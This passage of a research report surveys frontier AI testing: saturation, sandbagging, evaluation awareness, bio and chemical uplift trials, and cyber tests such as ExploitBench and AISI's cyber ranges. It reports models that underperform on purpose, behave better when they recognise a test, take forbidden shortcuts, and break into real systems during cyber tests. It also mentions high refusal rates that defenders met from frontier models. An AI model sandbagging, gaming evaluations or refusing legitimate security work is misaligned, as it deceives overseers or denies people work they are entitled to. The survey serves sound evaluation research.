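A test is saturated when the best models all score close to the maximum. The five models that CAISI compared scored between 97% and 100% on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, and between 42% and 80% on CAISI's private software test. The mathematics test can still identify a weak model, but it can't rank the strong ones or measure how far their ability exceeds it. Saturation is one reason developers say they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold for a dangerous ability, because the model has passed all their proxy tests and they have no harder ones.

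Harder tests can be expensive. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that someone had asked the testing company EquiStamp for a cyber test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. The company's chief executive, Chris Canal, said a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments were among the other bidders.

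### Late changes and short deadlines

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. Some test a checkpoint close to the final version and then use automated measures to check that later changes stay within bounds, but the Frontier Model Forum calls these techniques "not yet reliable". Its members therefore make cautious estimates of how much a model's abilities might still change. Developers could instead freeze the model and test that exact version, but they may not want to take the time.

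According to the Forum, automated comparisons with an older model take days, and a bottleneck assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something unexpected turns up. Some outside testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of the weeks they once had. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit, while larger tests were using more and more computing power.

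These shortages tend to lower scores, because testers with less time try fewer prompts, set lower budgets and make fewer attempts. A rushed test is therefore more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to report one the model lacks. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, traced the problem to companies giving access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outside testing to begin during training, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm inside the company before release. Early testing would also give outsiders more time, but the checkpoints they test might differ from the final model.

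### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Capability thresholds make this a serious concern, because a low score can spare a model from restrictions. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of December 2025*, frontier models already have the skills needed for sandbagging, since they can recognise tests and lower their performance to match a weaker system's. OpenAI's tests also found that Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to.

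It is much less clear whether models do this unprompted in tests of dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum wrote that it did not yet appear to be a significant risk, though some developers had begun to cross-check answers and look for suspicious reasoning. A score well below what earlier models or checkpoints would predict is another warning sign, although a fault in the test is often the simpler explanation. Further training on similar tasks may help testers tell the two apart. If a little training raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already.

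### Evaluation awareness

Sandbagging usually depends on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Awareness can distort results in other ways too, for example if a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. The models were shown 746 records of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which kind each one was. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

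These scores are probably an upper limit on how well models recognize tests unprompted, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Measuring this ability also required elicitation, because using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08.

Signs that a model recognizes a test also appear inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six open-weight models, including one from Alibaba's Qwen family. In all six, the detectors separated test prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 0.7. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which compared 37 open models, found that models' apparent skill at spotting tests was mostly sensitivity to benchmark format, while the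 internal signal did not depend on format. The different measures mostly did not correlate, so a single "awareness score" can mislead.

### American and Chinese models

Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness affects what its models do. It uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and counts the audit transcripts in which signs of test awareness connect to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that the share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the choices changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because the results would still be useful if awareness made the model slightly more polite in 43% of audits, but not if it stopped the model from sabotaging its work.

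A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

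*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models studied behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially. A false purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from the true one. peralice's added line mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured, so the two findings may be compatible.

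The most direct comparison of Chinese and American models comes from Neo Research, a testing laboratory in Singapore. It adapted an Anthropic test that puts models in fictional scenarios where someone threatens their goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives scores for awareness of being tested of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at nearly 80%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models scored near zero a few months earlier.

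It isn't clear exactly what these percentages measure. The Next Web describes them as cases where a model recognised the test and adjusted its behaviour, but also reports that DeepSeek's model recognised the scenario was fictional without consistently acting on it. Neo's researchers attribute the DeepSeek model's low score to weaker reasoning. If they are right, Chinese models will probably become more aware of tests as they improve, as American models have.

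### What testers do about it

Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested is not enough to rule out that it behaves differently in tests. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detectable mention of testing from a Nemotron model's reasoning, it still used the habit more often in tests, by 7 percentage points. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65 points. Because these models were specially trained to behave differently in tests, the size of the gaps is little guide to ordinary models, but the results do show that the behaviour can persist when the reasoning doesn't mention testing. Anthropic (2026) simulated failures in American and Chinese models and chose case studies from runs with no stated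 awareness of testing, a selection method with the same weakness.

Researchers can also interfere with a model's ability to recognize tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk. Its ordinary test results therefore probably made it look somewhat safer than it was. Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite error, so testers can't correct every result by the same amount. Outsiders can try this method on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, but they need the developer's help for a hosted model.

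Another approach is to make tests look more like real work. UK AISI did this when it tested whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research, and models struggled to tell its simulated coding sessions from real ones. Developers have an advantage because they hold records of real use. Replaying real conversations with a new model measures misbehaviour more accurately, according to the research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*. OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between tests and real use directly. Replaying conversations works better for everyday behaviour than for rare, extreme misuse, of which developers have few real examples.

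Li and colleagues want testers to publish how easily models can recognise each test, so that readers can judge how far to trust the results. Testers can also decline to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs often mentioned that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable.

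## Tests for biological and chemical weapons risk

Tests for biological and chemical weapons risk assess whether a model would remove an obstacle that now stops a would-be attacker. The obstacles depend on the attacker. A novice trying to make a known weapon may not know which steps to take or how to tell good advice from bad, and has little laboratory experience. A team of experts trying to make a new weapon has those skills but may lack time or a rare speciality. A model could help the novice a great deal and be nearly useless to the experts, so developers test for the two kinds of help separately.

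Far more of the published evidence concerns biology than chemistry. It ranges from written questions, which are quick and cheap, to laboratory trials, which take months but reflect the real danger much more closely.

### Written questions

The simplest tests question the model on its own and compare its answers with those of scientists. ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench question set, tests whether a model can correct a flawed laboratory procedure. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench does the same with procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training.

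The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question has four to ten statements, and the model scores only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 times with four statements and once in 1,024 times with ten. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts scored 22.2%, and that in earlier work a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues.

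Britain's testers found a similar pattern with private questions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions. Scientists with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models scored up to about 61% in biology, which is 60% higher than the biologists' score, and were quickly catching up with the chemists, who had outscored earlier models. On troubleshooting questions, the best models' scores were almost 90% higher than the experts' 44%. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts at giving advice based on photographs of laboratory problems.

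These scores show that expert advice is now easy to get for someone who can describe a problem precisely. But experts wrote the questions, so the problems were already well described. A novice may leave out an important detail or fail to notice that an answer is wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that for this reason, people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices.

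### Design tasks for agents

Agents with access to databases and specialist software can attempt a whole design instead of answering a single question. In UK AISI's tests, they could find the genetic information they needed but struggled to complete the design. A year later, *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether models could plan complete experiments in copying and joining DNA. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, at only 30.6%. On the tasks that required a full protocol, it passed 27.0% of the time. When given ten attempts at each of these 50 tasks, it solved 36.

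Astra rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge. It tended to omit checks that experienced molecular biologists routinely make, so they could repair many of its plans but novices could not. The benchmark scores plans, and nobody has used it to show how often a passing plan would work in the lab.

Some tests examine whether AI agents can use or rebuild biological software. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on choosing and operating such tools. The agents managed the first steps, which could lower the expertise an attacker needs, and the paper recommended testing their design ability next. UK AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, have built a test of whether coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited published information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools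 from a paper?* (2026) points out that some developers withhold parts of a tool to prevent misuse, which loses its value if an agent can fill in the rest.

### Experts working with the model

Developers use expert red-teaming to judge whether a model could help create a new weapon. Specialists work with the model on a demanding task, often a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, and other experts grade what they produce.

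Anthropic's exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, had one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

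But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and at computation but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. It seems to have saved the experts weeks of work on plans that the graders thought unlikely to succeed. That saving is uncertain because no team did the same task without the model, so the evidence for it is the graders' estimates and the participants' impressions.

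Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 remained below its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what score would have changed the decision. In June, Anthropic had already described its conclusion about the earlier Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but still placed it below the threshold, which concerns replacing rare experts. A model that doesn't replace experts can still remove a real obstacle for a weapons team that has them but is short of time, by speeding up their work.

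The automated tests behind these decisions are also aging. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the newest is an RNA design task that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8, more than three months before Mythos 5.1.

### Trials with novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues ran an uplift trial with 57 biology novices. Ten, with backgrounds such as English or philosophy, spent two months on written questions, alternating between using several leading AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long computer task, with or without AI, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

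Across eight sets of tasks, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a large effect that made them right about three and a half times as often. Zhang and colleagues call this "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they grow faster than accuracy does. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices went from 5.1% to 27.7% and overtook the experts.

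The exception was a long virology design task, on which novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without. Everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the advantage of having AI. If so, much of AI's benefit on other tasks may come from finding the right source. The result is unreliable, however, because the organisers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

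AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, for example 49% compared with 25% on a molecular biology test. People who learned to use the models better might therefore gain more than these participants did. Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of trouble with the models' safeguards, and concluded that the safeguards hardly reduced misuse. The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion, because participants may not have mentioned difficulties they had, and the models may not have been meant to refuse many of the questions.

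Other trials have asked people to write plans. UK AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with a group using the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory to confirm that its scoring made sense. Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 found a 2.53-fold improvement on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, according to the essay *How to solve AI biosecurity*. Early company trials often had perhaps eight to ten participants.

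A trial can compare a new model with an existing one instead of with no AI. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned work with a dangerous virus using either Reflection's new model, Beam, or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Aliases hid which model each person had. Reflection was assessing Beam's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models, so a strong Chinese model makes Beam's release easier to justify. The differences between the models were not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that they are equally helpful because the trial was so small. It also covered only one pathogen.

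### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had the internet alone. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

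For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from genetic material. The tasks used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants had goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. Staff judged the results without knowing which group a sample came from. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

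Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of those rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

The trial was too small for such a difficult task. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%. Because there were so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results are still evidence against the very large effect that Hong and colleagues had planned for.

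There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical one 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have no effect or slightly reduce the chance of success.

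The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker might have more time, better AI tools or more practice using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

### Does hands-on skill still stop novices?

Novices with AI did far better on written tests but hardly better in the laboratory. One explanation is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. In the laboratory study, known as the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold and move things. The AI group's belief that the models were helping also fell between weeks two and eight. People who think tacit knowledge is a lasting barrier add that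 only some of it can be written down as tips, and that a chatbot can't pass on the rest, which comes from years of personal practice.

The best evidence on the other side comes from the same trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. It finds that only 29 people had a workable plan by their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly. Because only 12 of the 56 finished, clumsy laboratory work looked like the main problem. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those.

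Bad advice had therefore caused many failures that looked like lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. This considerably weakens the case for relying on tacit knowledge. However, 41% may be too high for novices in general, since the people who arrived at a workable plan may also have been the most careful in the laboratory. The reanalysis does not change the trial's main result. It gives a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but a new trial would have to confirm this.

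Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. Someone can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They believe the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills. If so, spending eight weeks on the work, as novices did in the trial, may be a small obstacle to a determined attacker. But only about one in 17 participants completed the core tasks in that time, with or without AI, which suggests that learning individual techniques is easier than carrying out the whole sequence successfully.

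*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined individual can sometimes manage difficult practical work. It is weaker evidence about biology, where the material is alive and failures can be hard to diagnose. A single success also doesn't show how many others tried and failed.

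UK AISI reports that in its own studies, novices with AI have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success in their cell-growing task. The link AISI found may exist because more persistent people both used the model more and succeeded more often.

Automation could make the argument about hands-on skill less important. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn written requests into experiments and run the equipment. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) notes that people still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some breakdowns, and that the demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. A novice would also need access to such a laboratory, and its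 operators could refuse dangerous requests.

In 2025 OpenAI applied its safeguards for High biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run programs, although it acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help novices. A larger laboratory trial with current models would settle the question, but the longer such a trial takes to prepare, the further its models fall behind those on sale. Reflection's laboratory trials for its more capable models are at an early stage.

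## Tests for cyberattack capability

Cyberattacks are easier to test than laboratory work, because a model can carry out a whole attack on computers that the testers own, and a program can usually check whether the attack worked. The hard part is building a target that resembles a real one. The simplest tests are single puzzles, and the most realistic ones simulate an entire company network.

### Puzzles and known flaws

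Capture-the-flag puzzles come from competitions for security specialists. Each hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately flawed system, and a model succeeds if it submits the right flag. Cybench, a public set, has 40 puzzles from four competitions. UK AISI uses its own collection, with levels from non-expert to expert.

Puzzles test one skill at a time, using weaknesses their makers planted. CyberGym instead uses 1,507 flaws already found in 188 real software projects. The model gets a general description of a flaw and succeeds if it writes an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program. CVE-Bench requires agents to exploit known flaws in web applications, not just trigger them. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) cites a success rate of up to 13% for the best agents in the original CVE-Bench study.

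### Working exploits

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to do something the target's security should prevent. Lee and Brumley object that many earlier tests count a crash as success, although getting from a crash to control of the target is the hard part. Their test, ExploitBench, uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and Edge. The model receives the faulty version, a short description and the repair. It then has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one action, to build an exploit.

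ExploitBench gives credit for 16 abilities in five tiers. The tiers are reaching the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining limited control inside V8's protected memory, extending that control beyond the protected memory, and running code of the model's choosing. Only the last counts as full success. Programs do all the grading, and they check for control using a new random secret each time, so a model can't pass by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

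The benchmark in *ExploitGym* (2026) is much larger, with 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. To succeed, a model must fetch a flag by running unauthorized code, and a second AI model must confirm that it used the intended flaw. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview fetched 226 flags, 157 of them through the intended flaw. The total of 226 is the better guide to danger because an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, though the 157 is better for comparing models on the same tasks.

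ExploitGym's main test gives each model two hours to attack a target with some of its defences switched off. Lee and Brumley kept the defences on and limited the number of turns instead of the time, because a time limit penalises models whose providers are running slowly. In ExploitGym, some models took about eight times as many turns as others in the two hours. However, a turn limit favours models that reason at greater length in each turn.

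Anthropic's SCONE-bench measures how much money models can steal, in simulation, from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. On 12 contracts whose flaws became public after the models' training data ended, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

### Searching for unknown flaws

In an open-ended search, testers give a model current software, and the model succeeds if it finds a previously unknown flaw that someone can confirm, preferably with a working exploit. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found such flaws in open-source and closed-source software with minimal human steering, and in many cases turned them into exploits.

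Finding unpublished flaws is the most convincing evidence of a model's skill, because the model can't have memorised them. It is also the hardest evidence to turn into a score. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, and a second model searching the same program after the repairs would face a harder task. Cheng and colleagues called such searches helpful for showcasing a model's abilities, but wanted benchmarks that could measure those abilities precisely.

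### One run through a cyber range

UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on the network of a small, weakly defended company. The model starts with access to the network and must copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. It works through agent software on a computer with standard security-testing tools.

The model has to explore the network, gain access to more machines and accounts, and work out how unfamiliar software behaves before it can reach the database. The attack has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that these form nine milestones, which testers use to give partial credit. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than the model can take in at once, so the agent software condenses the record of earlier work during the run.

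AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three full runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18, little more than Opus 4.6's average. More tokens would probably have helped, because its performance was still improving at the token limit.

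### From tasks to hours of human work

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. To track progress, it relies on shorter, self-contained tasks, using a method it describes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses each model's success rates to calculate the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes.

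In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or almost threefold growth a year.

Mythos Preview then succeeded every time on all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. No task takes longer than 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell at what length the model would start to fail. Without the low token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a length. AISI couldn't estimate one from its ranges either, because it had only two. Partial credit is also hard to convert into hours, since a run that completes half the steps may have done much more or much less than half the work.

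### How the puzzles wore out

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company's models scored 27% on capture-the-flag puzzles in August 2025 and 76% that November. In April 2026, Anthropic ran 35 of the Cybench puzzles on Mythos Preview ten times each, and the model solved them every time. Anthropic concluded that Cybench no longer revealed enough about frontier models. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

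Anthropic shifted its focus to CyberGym and to flaws in real software. But Mythos Preview already scored 83% on CyberGym, up from 67% for Opus 4.6, and models soon scored highly on newer exploit tests too. Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026, and when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, it reported that the model scored 100% on the test.

OpenAI also used a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored only 39.0% on that version and 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Contamination may explain part of the drop, because people had more time to publish exploits for the older flaws. The newer flaws may also be harder. Testers can keep updating a test this way, but scores from different months are then hard to compare.

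Another approach is to use harder targets and give credit for partial success. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduces a test that checks for five kinds of partial control over the cores of Windows and Linux.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write that the model's skill at developing exploits was one of the main reasons for its limited release. They worried more about its ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine the pieces into complete attacks than about its ability to find flaws.

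One of the tests behind that decision used flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser, which Anthropic had found with the help of Opus 4.6 and Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. In a new test of 250 runs, Mythos Preview reliably identified the most promising flaws and built exploits for them. Almost every success used the same two flaws, so the number of successes overstates the range of its skill, but it did better than earlier models even without those two. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox and other outer defences, so a success would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

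ExploitBench results later supported the decision. Mythos Preview fully succeeded on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test. None of the eight publicly available models fully succeeded on any flaw under the same conditions, though GPT-5.5 did on one when it used OpenAI's own agent software. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and ExploitBench's creators verified the results. For one flaw, Mythos Preview used a plan that Lee had privately discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complex. Nobody had published that technique for the flaw, so the model is unlikely to have memorized it.

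In outside tests, an early version of the model could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox or complete Cooling Tower, AISI's cyber range simulating an industrial site. A later checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence, the sceptics argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch caused no catastrophe. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, though the later version completed it twice as often. GPT-5.5 did not match Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test closest to Anthropic's main concern. GPT-5.5's uneventful launch is therefore weak evidence that a general release of Mythos Preview would have been safe.

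Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners through Project Glasswing. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the project as an effort to help secure the world's most critical software. Anthropic monitored the partners' use for misuse, but its filters did not block their requests.

### Zero Energy

AISI went on to build harder ranges. On 1 December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, the hardest so far, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route planted for the attacker to find, and its security controls are stronger. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's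 National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

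Sol's failures show that the range was not easy, and the two newer models clearly did far better. Their reliability is less certain, because a model that succeeds in 78% of runs would still have about a one-in-20 chance of succeeding in 12 out of 12. More importantly, every run used the same network, so even a perfect record doesn't show how often the models would succeed against other networks.

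AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what someone could do after stealing a model or bypassing its protections, not what an ordinary user could do. They also don't show whether OpenAI is ahead of its competitors, because AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other developers' models.

### What ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real company, staff who noticed an intruder could cut off its access partway through the attack. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. That finding is still serious, because criminals can choose weakly defended targets.

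Models may have improved least at stealth. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, tested this skill separately. On individual tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol, and 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. On evasion it scored 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. A cyber range that doesn't penalize easily detected attacks would not reveal this weakness.

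Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI, by contrast, said its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached the Critical level, which OpenAI defines partly by attacks on hardened targets. The two findings may be compatible, because Zero Energy follows many good security practices but may not be as well defended as Irregular's hardest targets. They show how much a rating can depend on what testers mean by "hardened".

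Testers could make ranges more realistic by adding human defenders who respond to attacks, as AISI has proposed, but this would make each run slower and harder to repeat exactly. Connecting a range to the internet would also add realism, but models in some cyber tests have already broken into real companies' systems.

### The same skill in defence

The ability to find software flaws helps both companies repairing their software and people attacking it, so a capability test can't distinguish between these uses. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview classifies activities by how often they are legitimate. It treats computer worms as prohibited because legitimate uses are very rare, developing exploits as "high risk dual use" because some uses are legitimate, and finding flaws as "dual use" because legitimate uses are frequent.

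Safeguards can only roughly separate defenders from attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The following month, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people protecting essential services. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 to hand requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 when its filters detect cyber work, so Fable 5 is about as capable as Opus 4.8 at such work, for defenders and attackers alike.

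This overlap makes a capability threshold hard to set. If developers set it at finding flaws, they would restrict much ordinary security work. If they set it at novel attacks on hardened systems, as OpenAI does for its Critical level, a model could endanger many poorly defended organisations before reaching it. OpenAI's lower High level covers some of that gap, but it includes both Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, and any stronger model that falls just short of Critical.

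The danger also depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. A model that finds a thousand flaws is less useful to attackers if the software's owners have already used it to find and fix them. A limited release gives defenders a head start, but it may be short. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months.

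## Tests for automated AI research and loss of control

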